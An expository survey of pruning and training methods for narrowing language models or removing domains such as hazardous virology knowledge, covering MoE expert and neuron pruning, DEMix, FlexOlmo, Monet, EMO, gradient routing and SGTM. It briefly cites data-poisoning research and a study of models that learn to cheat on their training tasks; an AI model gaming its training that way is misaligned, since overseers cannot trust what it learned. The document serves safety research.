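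An attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens, in shares that add up to 1. When none of them is relevant, a model tends to put the spare attention on a marker at the very start of the text, which carries little information. This "attention sink" helps keep the model stable as it writes. The 12 neurons have unusually large outputs, between 7 and 450 times the median. Zeroing them cut the attention on the opening marker by about 70% in the middle layers, where the sink is strongest. According to He and colleagues, a model needs this stability at every token of a long answer, whereas it needs only one token to answer a multiple-choice question. They describe the link as a strong association because they did not zero other neurons with similarly large outputs for comparison.

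The model's answers support this account. He and colleagues sorted all 1,319 GSM8K answers by type. The share with proper worked reasoning fell from 60% to 4%. About 31% of the answers now repeated the question, sometimes with the names changed, and 7.5% were blank. All ten "correct" answers were coincidences. A model that had lost only its arithmetic would still set out the problem but make calculation errors, like the shortened Llama that calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

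The drop on HumanEval is further evidence, because removing the 12 neurons most important for mathematics problems also left the model barely able to write code. These neurons ranked in the more important half for all eight tests in the study, including the knowledge tests. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that neurons of the same kind were responsible when a small extra cut severely damaged Llama-2-7B. The main difficulty for this explanation is that the model kept 69% of its score on MBPP, which also requires writing code.

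After dropping layers from a model, Shrestha and colleagues asked it for sums with one-digit answers. Giving the damaged model the same test would help show how much mathematics it could still do. If it could do these sums, retraining might only need to repair the attention pattern to restore its mathematical ability.

### What different tasks share

For each of the eight tests, He and colleagues identified the half of the neurons that pruning would keep. Two halves chosen at random would share 50% of their neurons. The two mathematics tests shared 65%, the two coding tests 67% and the two Chinese tests 70%, while tests from different areas shared between 54% and 64%. Which neurons pruning keeps therefore depends on the domain, but only modestly.

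Whether a test requires a written answer predicts the damage from deleting the 12 neurons better than the test's overlap with mathematics does. GSM8K shared 59.7% of its neurons with MMLU and 59.3% with HumanEval, yet MMLU kept 83% of its above-chance score and HumanEval kept 13%. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that the model kept its knowledge because knowledge overlaps less with mathematics.

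About 4.9% of the neurons were in the kept half for all eight tests, whereas eight random halves would have only 0.4% in common. Deleting this shared core reduced MMLU to 5.1% and every other test to almost zero. An MMLU score so far below guessing means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The core includes the 12 neurons with very large outputs, so its importance doesn't show that it stores reasoning or general knowledge. It may consist largely of neurons the model needs to produce any usable output. Either way, every specialist has to keep it. Deleting the 4.0% of neurons that no test needed did little harm, apart from lowering MATH from 13.0% to 8.7%.

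The next table shows how narrow the abilities of the pruned Qwen1.5-MoE models were. The last column combines results from several of these models, because each test used the one calibrated on text from the test's own domain.

| Test | Full model | Half the experts deleted, calibrated on GSM8K | Half the neurons deleted, calibrated on GSM8K | Half the neurons deleted, calibrated on the test's own domain |
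|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| MATH | 13.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| HumanEval | 32.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| MBPP | 24.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 20.5 |
| MMLU | 59.3 | 36.5 | 48.1 | 50.3 |

The neuron-pruned mathematics version kept 97% of its score on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, but only about a fifth of its coding ability. A version calibrated on code kept 65% of its HumanEval score and 83% of its MBPP score, so most of the mathematics version's coding loss came from the choice of domain. Different prompts could explain part of the gap, since the paper doesn't make clear whether all these tests used the same ones. The mathematics version also lost nearly two-thirds of its score on MATH, so it specializes in school word problems more than in mathematics generally.

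Deleting neurons instead of whole experts helped the model keep its target ability much more than it helped remove other abilities. The two versions pruned for mathematics were about equally bad at coding, but the neuron-pruned one kept almost twice as much school mathematics. It also kept 67% of its above-chance MMLU score, compared with 34% for the expert-pruned one. That extra knowledge benefits an operator who wants to save memory, but makes neuron pruning worse for one who wants a model without it.

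### Do experts specialise by subject?

Researchers disagree about whether experts correspond to subjects. Dong and colleagues found separate mathematics, coding and science experts in DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that they do, but the earlier work on Mixtral found that routing mostly followed syntax. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal representations, not necessarily domain expertise. A router receives only a token's representation, which is a list of numbers, so it tends to send tokens with similar lists to the same experts, whether or not a person would group them under the same subject.

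They agree that experts specialise. If the router sent every kind of input to the same experts, many experts would end up as duplicates and waste the model's weights. But they argue that nothing in ordinary training makes the specialisms match human categories, so a developer who wants experts that match subjects has to train for it, as EMO's developers did. Specialisation is also hard to measure in models trained on real text, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), which notes that experts clearly specialise on artificial data with well-defined clusters.

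Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tried to resolve the dispute by looking at neurons. Their measure, RAMP (Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling), scores neuron i in an expert by

I(i) = √(Σ over tokens of [g(t) × aᵢ(t)]²) × ‖wᵢ‖,

where g(t) is the expert's gate value for token t, aᵢ(t) is the neuron's output and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its column in W_down. For a single token, the score is the size of what the neuron adds to the layer's output. A neuron that adds 3 on one token and 4 on another scores √(9 + 16) = 5. Unlike Fisher importance, RAMP needs no slopes, but it measures how much a neuron contributes, not whether the contribution helps.

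Zhou and colleagues applied it to six models: three recent Qwen models, Qwen1.5-MoE, GLM-4.7-Flash and OLMoE. They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code was the ninth group. For each group, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons on average, depending on the model, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

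This division is much sharper than the one He and colleagues found, partly because the comparison covers only the top sixteenth of the neurons instead of the top half. The form of the text also explains some of the difference. Within one subject, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions shared only 35% of their top neurons on average. A pruning method that deletes the neurons for answering medical questions may therefore leave many of those for ordinary medical text, and vice versa.

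Vocabulary alone can't explain the division. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the few tokens that appeared in every text sample, and 74 to 91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The model evidently uses different neurons for the same token in different contexts. Still, the neurons it uses for these tokens overlap more across groups than those it uses for average text, as expected if routing depends partly on the token itself.

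Their answer to the dispute is that specialised neurons sit in mixed experts but are unevenly spread among them. Depending on the model, 13 to 23% of experts held a disproportionate share of a given group's neurons, and together they held 66 to 83% of the neurons that ranked highly for that group alone. The router also sent these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of that group's tokens. An expert can therefore hold a disproportionate share of the mathematics neurons and still contain neurons for medicine. This fits the results for DeepSeek-R1, where pruning experts only partly narrowed the model's abilities.

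In OLMoE, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was already about 50 points after 20 billion tokens of training, and it barely changed afterwards. But the neurons that mattered most kept changing during pretraining, and the rank correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. Instruction fine-tuning then changed the ranking a little, and later stages hardly changed it. An operator could probably reuse a list of a domain's neurons across the later versions of one model, but would need a new list for a model from another training run.

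### Whether finer cuts make a narrower model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models needed these neurons by zeroing the top 10% for one group at a time. With the coding neurons zeroed, all six models scored at most 0.4% on both coding tests. With either set of mathematics neurons zeroed, none scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. Zeroing a random 10% never lowered any test score by more than 16 points, so the damage depended on which neurons were removed.

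The paper reports only the tests that match the deleted group. These results would be good evidence that a domain can be removed only if other abilities had survived. RAMP ranks neurons by their total contribution and doesn't compare wanted with unwanted text, so each set probably includes neurons that every ability depends on, such as those behind the attention sink. The model without coding neurons may have been unable to write anything. Running it on GSM8K would show whether it had lost coding or its ability to write answers.

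A comparison that Zhou and colleagues included for another purpose is a better test of narrowing. They used the Fisher method to delete half the neurons in every expert in all six models, calibrating once on GSM8K and once on MBPP. The table shows three of the models, with retained shares in brackets.

| Model | Calibrated on | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | (full model) | 97.1 | 98.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
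| | Mathematics | 81.1 (84%) | 12.8 (13%) | 11.2 (13%) | 64.1 (65%) |
| | Code | 52.3 (54%) | 73.2 (75%) | 52.4 (61%) | 66.3 (69%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | (full model) | 96.7 | 96.3 | 91.8 | 82.5 |
| | Mathematics | 87.3 (90%) | 15.2 (16%) | 21.2 (23%) | 65.9 (71%) |
| | Code | 63.8 (66%) | 65.9 (68%) | 61.0 (66%) | 66.7 (73%) |
| OLMoE | (full model) | 68.2 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 53.8 |
| | Mathematics | 46.2 (68%) | 1.2 (3%) | 0.8 (3%) | 36.2 (39%) |
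| | Code | 26.5 (39%) | 17.1 (46%) | 14.0 (49%) | 39.7 (51%) |

The mathematics versions lost most of their coding ability but could still write out solutions to mathematics problems, so a general failure to write can't explain the loss. The coding versions kept much more of their coding ability, and less of their mathematics, than the mathematics versions did. Both versions of a model lost the same number of neurons, so the difference comes from the calibration text. Pruning therefore did narrow the models, most of all OLMoE, whose mathematics version kept only 3% of its coding ability. The coding versions narrowed less. In Qwen3.6, the coding version kept about as much of its mathematics (66%) as of its coding.

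The results for knowledge were different. Within each Qwen model in the table, the two versions scored within about two points of each other on MMLU, so the loss of roughly 30% was mostly general damage. The models kept most of their general knowledge even though neither calibration set was chosen to protect it, so these figures offer little reassurance to an operator worried about what a coding model knows about toxins.

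The method also failed outright in some cases. The version of Qwen3-30B pruned to keep its coding ability scored zero on HumanEval and 1.4% on MBPP, which are both coding benchmarks. He et al. had good results with the same model on mathematics, but they calibrated on worked reasoning and let the number of deleted neurons vary between experts.

Zhou and colleagues designed their pruning method, RAMPr, to avoid narrowing the model to one domain. It combines RAMP scores from eleven domains to choose one set of neurons to keep for all of them. One version adds up the scores, and the other protects any neuron that matters a lot to at least one domain. With a quarter of the neurons deleted, the first version kept 91 to 98% of the full models' performance. With half deleted, it kept 61 to 88%. Because every expert gets smaller, the model also does less computation per token, which deleting whole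 experts doesn't achieve.

At the 50% cut on Qwen3-30B, REAP, which deletes whole experts, left HumanEval at 87.8%, slightly above the full model's 87.2%, but lowered MMLU from 79.5% to 50.2%. RAMPr's first version did almost the opposite, keeping MMLU at 73.3% while HumanEval fell to 0.6%. Recalibrating RAMPr on ordinary text alone, without multiple-choice questions, raised HumanEval to 63.4% but reduced the share of multiple-choice performance retained from 91% to 80%. REAP, the coarser method, therefore produced the better coding model here, though the comparison puts RAMPr at a disadvantage because it was meant to preserve eleven domains at once. Calibrating both methods on code alone would be a fairer test.

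Precise targeting might work better for removing a domain than for keeping one. Zhou and colleagues found that 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons, depending on the model, ranked highly for no other group they examined. Deleting only these exclusive neurons would spare the shared core and many of the neurons that other subjects use. But the unwanted ability might survive on the shared neurons, just as mathematical ability largely survived when Dong and colleagues deleted DeepSeek-R1's mathematics-specific experts. Zeroing the exclusive neurons and running every test, including those for the other groups, would show how much of a domain depends on them.

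## Models trained so that domains can be taken out: DEMix, Monet and EMO

Except for the toy networks trained with a group lasso, the pruned models discussed so far were not trained to keep subjects separate, so pruning had to rely on whatever divisions had formed on their own. A developer who plans to remove parts later can create those divisions during training. Mixture-of-experts models suit this well because the developer only has to influence which text trains which expert.

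### One expert per source of text

The most direct way to make a domain removable is to assign experts by label. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained language models on eight sources: newswire sentences, computer science papers, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts, one per source. During training, each token of a court opinion went only to the legal expert. The attention heads and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens) were trained on all eight sources.

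New text may have no domain label, so a DEMix model weights its experts by how well each has predicted the text so far. Suppose a model has only a legal expert and a medical expert, which start with equal weights. If the legal expert gave the preceding words four times the probability that the medical expert did, the legal expert gets a weight of 0.8 and the medical expert 0.2.

To test removal, Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert at a time in their smallest model and measured perplexity on that expert's source. They also trained new models without that source, a baseline that most pruning studies lack. The last column below shows what share of the benefit of training on a source was lost when its expert was switched off. The benefit is measured in prediction error, the logarithm of perplexity.

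| Source | Perplexity, expert present | Expert removed | Never trained on the source | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 91% |
| Amazon reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 87% |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 82% |
| Newswire | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 78% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 74% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 71% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | over 100% |
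| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | over 100% |

Removing one expert therefore took away most of what the model had gained from a source, but more than a quarter of the gain from medical papers remained. It probably remained in the attention heads and embeddings, which were trained on every source. Gururangan and colleagues warn that, because of these shared parts, removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the domain. The figures above 100% may come from the baseline, because each retrained model had an expert for out-of-copyright books in place of the missing source, and general prose probably helps to predict web pages and news.

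The side effects of removing an expert should be very small. If the software picks the expert by label, removing the medical expert cannot change how the model handles court opinions, because tokens from court opinions never pass through the medical expert. With weighted mixing, removing an expert has some effect on other domains, since the model treated Reddit comments as about 80% Reddit, 11% web pages and 8% news.

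Keeping a single expert also narrows the model, and how much depends on the expert's source. Each expert predicted its own source best. The newswire and medical experts did badly on most other sources, while the experts for web pages and news articles did much better because their own sources cover many subjects.

Labels are a crude way to divide text, however. In the largest models, choosing experts by label gave the same average perplexity as a dense model (13.8) but did worse on web pages, news and Reddit. A weighted mix of the experts lowered the average to 13.4. The DEMix model had about 7 billion parameters in total, compared with the dense model's 1.3 billion, although both took the same computation to train.

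### Freezing the shared parts

In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) froze the shared parts. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. For each of seven further datasets, such as news, code and mathematics, they then added one expert and trained only that expert and its router entry, keeping the attention heads and the public expert fixed. Deleting an expert and its router entry therefore removes every weight that its dataset changed. DEMix does not guarantee this.

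This guarantees that the data are gone, but the model may keep the ability. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news articles and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. But the public model, trained on web text with the news filtered out, already scored 76.0 on the news-writing test, against 80.7 for the full combination. Other text had evidently taught it most of what the test requires. In mathematics, the public model scored only 8.2 and the combined one 48.5, so removing the mathematics expert could take away a lot.

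FlexOlmo is less useful for building a specialist because the public expert stays in place with all its knowledge. The paper does report scores that make single experts look very narrow. For example, the code expert got 29.5% on MMLU, against 55.9% for the public model. But according to Hugging Face's *Flex public 7B 1T*, these scores are for dense models, not the mixture-of-experts model. They show how much ability a model loses when it is trained further on one subject, not what an expert cut out of the combined model could do.

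### A quarter of a million small experts

Monet has no labels and far more experts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, argue that the experts in ordinary models cover unrelated concepts because there are too few of them. Each layer of their models has 262,144. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they build each expert from two stored pieces. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

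Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ,

where Uᵢ and bᵢ form one of 512 first halves, and Vⱼ and cⱼ form one of 512 second halves. The number of combinations is 512 × 512 = 262,144, but the memory needed grows only with the 1,024 halves. A second version, which did better on most tests, splits the experts lengthwise instead.

Some of these experts have clear specialities. One responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. The word fragment "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian".

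Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router's probability for that expert was at least twice as high in that subject as in any other. To remove a subject, they switched off its experts. They then tested the 1.4-billion-weight model on 14 subject groups from MMLU, six of which are in the table.

| Subject removed | Share of experts switched off | Change in that subject (points) | Largest fall elsewhere (points) |
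|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.9% | −5.5 | Biology, −2.4 |
| Biology | 2.5% | −4.7 | Health, −1.9 |
| Health | 4.0% | −3.2 | Chemistry, −1.0 |
| Mathematics | 1.1% | −3.1 | Business, −1.5 |
| Physics | 1.4% | −1.2 | Chemistry, −1.7 |
| Law | 3.0% | −0.8 | Engineering, −1.4 |

Across all 14 subjects, the targeted score fell by 2.7 points on average and the other scores by about 0.2. The side effects of removing chemistry and biology fell on neighbouring subjects, as one would expect if related subjects share experts.

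The falls look small partly because the model scored only about 35% on MMLU to begin with, ten points above guessing. An average fall of 2.7 points therefore removes about a quarter of its above-chance score. Some of the falls could also be due to chance. The engineering group has only 145 questions, so its fall of 4.1 points is a difference of six questions. Removing law barely changed the law score, so either the model had little legal knowledge or the switched-off experts did not hold much of it.

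The same procedure was much less precise in other models. In OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, switching off the biology experts lowered the biology score by 1.7 points, while switching off the law experts lowered it by 6.7. The comparison is somewhat biased in Monet's favor because no OLMoE expert met the twofold rule, so Park and colleagues had to use a looser one. In a dense Llama-style model, they also switched off about 6% of neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of the experts in Monet.

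The effects were larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and tested it on six languages, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed. Removing a language's experts lowered the model's score in that language by 9.1 points (JavaScript) to 30.6 points (Python), while scores in the other five languages fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. The number of experts removed doesn't explain the difference, since 11% were switched off for JavaScript and under 4% for Python.

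The failed Python answers suggest that part of what the model lost was the ability to choose the right programming language. Asked to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, the model wrote the opening of a C program. For another problem, it wrote shell commands to start a web server. A model can fail this way and still understand Python code, much as Qwen3-30B kept solving French problems after it stopped answering in French.

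To reduce toxic language, Park and colleagues switched off the experts whose use rose with the toxicity of the text. They gave the model toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. With all experts on, 93% of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Switching off 4.1% of the experts reduced that to 77% without lowering the average score on eight general tests. Switching off 14.4% reduced it to 56% and lowered the average score by about one point. It seems that either toxicity is spread across more experts than chemistry is, or correlation is a poor way to find the experts responsible.

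Monet switches an expert off with a mask but leaves its weights in the file, so anyone who has the file can switch the expert back on. Deleting the weights permanently would also affect many other experts, because each expert is made of two halves and each half is shared by 512 experts.

Later work also casts some doubt on whether so many experts are necessary. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect a concept from the outputs of a few neurons. In ordinary MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough, while in dense models one neuron did much worse than several. If single neurons in ordinary experts are already that specific, deleting neurons might achieve much of what Monet does with its many experts.

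### EMO: one pool of experts per document

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced EMO, which needs neither labels nor a special kind of expert. It relies on documents usually staying on one subject. During training, all the tokens of a document must choose their experts from the same limited pool, and different documents can have different pools.

The router first gives every token t a probability pₜ(i) for each expert i, as usual. The pool D for a document of T tokens is then

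D = the d experts with the highest values of (1/T) Σ pₜ(i), summing over the document's tokens.

Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the probabilities inside it are rescaled to add up to 1. Each token then uses its top k experts from the pool.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool size is two. A fragment of a biology document might get these probabilities:

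| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| enzyme | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| binds | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The pool contains experts A and B. In a standard model, "the" would go to expert C, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Here C is outside the pool, so "the" goes to B, with a rescaled gate value of 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71. After many documents like this one, the biology experts have learned to process articles and prepositions as well as terms for enzymes, so they can later work without the rest of the model. However, several groups of experts must learn the same basic grammar, which uses up capacity.

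Wang and colleagues checked this by grouping tokens by the experts the router favoured. In a standard model, the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so each document's tokens were scattered across many groups. In EMO, the groups were subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same group.

### Balancing the load and varying the pool

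Training an MoE model normally includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because the router might otherwise settle on a few and leave the rest untrained. The penalty is proportional to

n × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is its average router probability. If four experts share the work equally, this comes to 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If a biology document uses only A and B, half the time each, it comes to 4 × (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2.

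Training software usually computes the penalty separately on each processor, which may hold only a few documents. The penalty would then favor spreading the biology document's tokens over all four experts, which the pool is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues instead counted tokens across all the processors. If a law document on another processor uses only C and D, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens overall, and the penalty falls back to 1. The experts can therefore be used evenly overall while each document uses only a few of them. When Wang and colleagues computed the penalty locally, training became unstable.

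The pool size also varied randomly between documents, from the 8 experts that a token uses up to all 127 that the router can choose. In shorter trial runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6% with all of them. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

### How much a small subset keeps

The main EMO model has 14 billion weights, uses about 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its baseline, the standard MoE model from the retained-share example, has the same design and training data. Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 16 subject areas, ranked the experts for each area by average router probability on sample questions, and kept only the highest-ranked. The table shows the subsets' average score on questions in their own areas, with retained shares in brackets.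 The middle column is for a model that was trained in the standard way and followed the pool rule only for a final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule added at the end | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| 25% | 41.4 (92%) | 38.8 (80%) | about 32 (43%) |
| 12.5% | 39.9 (84%) | 35.4 (60%) | about 27 (14%) |

EMO lost about 1 point when cut to a quarter of its experts and 3 when cut to an eighth, far less than the standard model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full EMO and the version with an eighth of its experts both scored about 12%. With a sixteenth of its experts, EMO still wrote coherent sentences, but when asked for the yearly cost of four car washes a month at $15 each, it calculated only the monthly cost, $60. The standard model cut to the same size produced strings of digits and equals signs.

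In the standard model, EASY-EP, the method used on DeepSeek-R1, selected experts better than the simple ranking when more experts remained, but the score still fell steeply as the subset shrank. EMO did about equally well with either method, and a single sample question with worked examples was enough to choose its experts. ModuleFormer, an earlier design with the same goal, trained the router to tie particular tokens to particular experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard model and degraded badly with fewer than 40% of its experts.

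The middle column may matter most in practice, because a developer might be able to convert an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. About 5% extra training under the pool rule recovered much of the benefit.

How much a standard model loses when experts are removed probably also depends on its size and design. DeepSeek-R1 was trained without document pools, yet it kept most of its mathematics and science scores with only a quarter of its experts. The gap between EMO and a standard model could be smaller at that scale, but nobody has trained a model with document pools anywhere near that size.

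The pool rule costs the full model a little.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five written-answer tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched. The differences are small, but EMO was also behind on the same four tests in a shorter run of 130 billion tokens, so it probably does perform slightly worse. This may be because several groups of experts have to learn the same grammar.

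### What a subset knows outside its own domain

Wang and colleagues tested each subset only on the domain they had chosen it for. The paper and its appendices contain no score for the biology experts on law, or for the mathematics experts on history. The reported results are therefore consistent with a biology subset having lost all its ability in law or kept most of it. Good retention in the chosen domain makes EMO a good way to save memory, but it does not show that any other ability has been removed.

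Expert use gives some indirect evidence of removal. Wang and colleagues took documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 subjects and compared how heavily each subject used each expert. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, particularly in later layers. In early layers, expert use varied little by subject in either model. A biology subset would therefore lack many of the later-layer experts that legal text normally uses.

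Other experts may compensate for the missing ones, though, as they probably did when DeepSeek-R1 lost its mathematics-specific experts. EMO's remaining experts may be unusually good substitutes in general language, because the pool rule forced each group to learn it, but they would have been trained on less legal text. It is hard to predict how these two effects balance.

As subsets of randomly picked experts shrank, their scores quickly fell to the level of guessing, so the parts that every subset keeps can't answer MMLU questions by themselves. But a random subset may fail because its experts weren't trained to work together, a problem that a biology subset doesn't have.

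The closest thing to an off-domain test is MMLU's "other" category, which mixes miscellaneous subjects. In the models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO subsets chosen for this category did worse than small models of the same size trained from scratch, whereas on specific subjects they did as well or better. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. The result suggests that no small group of experts covers everything, but the experts were still chosen for the category on which they were tested.

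Every subset also keeps the embeddings and, in each layer, one shared expert and all the attention heads. These parts learned from the whole trillion tokens, so any knowledge of toxins in them remains whichever experts are kept. In DEMix, up to 29% of the benefit of a source remained after its expert was removed. That gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem, but the models are too different to assume the same figure here.

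A developer could leave out the shared expert with little loss of accuracy. In the shorter runs with a fixed pool size, a version without a shared expert scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU as a full model but slightly higher at every reduced size. With 32 experts, for example, it scored 37.2%, against 36.6% for the version with a shared expert. Fine-tuning mostly erased these differences. The attention heads are harder to leave out. Freezing them, as FlexOlmo does, would prevent later data from changing them, but EMO learns all its subjects at once.

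The missing measurement would be easy to make because the EMO model and its standard counterpart are both public. It would involve testing each of 16 subsets on all 16 subject areas, as Dong and colleagues did on a smaller scale with DeepSeek-R1. Briefly retraining the subsets on the subjects they lost would then test whether the knowledge was gone.

Wang and colleagues also suggest using EMO to remove a domain instead of keeping only one, but they did not test this. Developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children, or for biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. However, the pool rule divides experts by what documents tend to be about, and a paper on how a virus spreads may well share its pool with ordinary medicine. A developer who already knows which knowledge needs to be removed can instead specify it during training, for example with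 gradient masking, which confines what the model learns from chosen text to chosen weights.

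## Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts: SGTM, GRAM and REX

The most direct way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model is data filtering, which leaves the relevant text out of the training data, so there is nothing to delete afterward. But filtering depends on labels that identify the text, and a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories has to train two models. Gradient masking is meant to achieve nearly the same result with one training run, by confining most of what the model learns from hazardous text to weights that the developer can later delete.

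### Gradient routing

Each step of training starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass that follows, the training software works back from the error, unit by unit, to find the gradient for each weight and so which way to change it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed weighting this backward signal differently for different text. If a unit v feeds into later units u, its slope becomes

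routed slope at v = Σ α(v, u) × (routed slope at u) × ∂u/∂v, summed over the later units u.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning along that connection without changing the forward pass. For example, if a neuron affects the error through two connections, which contribute slopes of 0.3 and 0.5 on a page about viruses, ordinary training uses the total, 0.8. If the developer blocks the second connection for virology text, the neuron learns from that page with a slope of 0.3, while other text still trains it through both connections.

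Routing a little text can affect where the model stores a much broader subject. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers, unrouted words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to align with that position. They call this absorption. They think the labelled text creates neurons that are useful for the wider subject, and that these neurons then help to predict related unlabelled text. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

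The researchers trained a model of 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability on the fifth of them that mention trees or forests. They added spare neurons, routed words from those stories to them, deleted the neurons after training and briefly repaired the model. When every such story was labelled, removal by data filtering withstood retraining best. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining, but the model got worse at other stories as the amount of routed text grew.

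Their test on hazardous knowledge is less convincing. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology to a small region of the early layers. Deleting that region raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. After a short repair on general text and a very small amount of biology retraining, the error was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on general text, so the remaining loss was targeted but small. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since applied the idea to models that learn to cheat on their training tasks.

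### SGTM's masking rules

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. All other weights are general weights. During training, the method handles each piece of text according to its label.

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that change |
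|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | General weights only | General weights only |
| No label | All | All |

For unwanted text, the software calculates every gradient in the backward pass, then sets those for the general weights to zero before it updates the model. Labelled biology text therefore can't change the general weights. For safe text, the software sets the reserved weights to zero in the forward pass, so the general weights have to learn to predict ordinary text without them. Otherwise the model might come to rely on the reserved neurons for grammar or punctuation, and deleting them would damage its performance on all text. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

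The earlier version of gradient routing blocked the signal at the neurons' outputs, which distorted the gradients of weights further back. It also let unwanted text change some of the weights that carry a layer's results onward. SGTM avoids both problems by calculating all the gradients before discarding any. In a comparison on Wikipedia, the model trained with the earlier version predicted text about as well by the end of training as a filtered model did 20% of the way through.

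### Why mislabelled text matters

Nobody can label a training set of trillions of tokens perfectly. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Filtering with it would discard over 8% of the training data. A less aggressive filter would discard less but miss more hazardous text. These misses may be more serious at larger scale, because research on data poisoning suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow.

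Absorption would make such mistakes less harmful. Suppose that predicting a sentence about viruses correctly requires a total contribution of 10 from the network, and that the reserved weights already supply 8 from earlier labelled text. When the network then trains on an unlabelled virology article, the shortfall is only 2, so the general weights learn little from it. In a filtered model nothing supplies the 8, so the general weights have to learn all 10 from the articles the filter missed.

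Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by training small models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the general weights. By the same measure, a filter leaks 100% of what it misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest is tiny.

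The gradients partly support the absorption account. Unlabeled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But it also changed the general weights almost as much as English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

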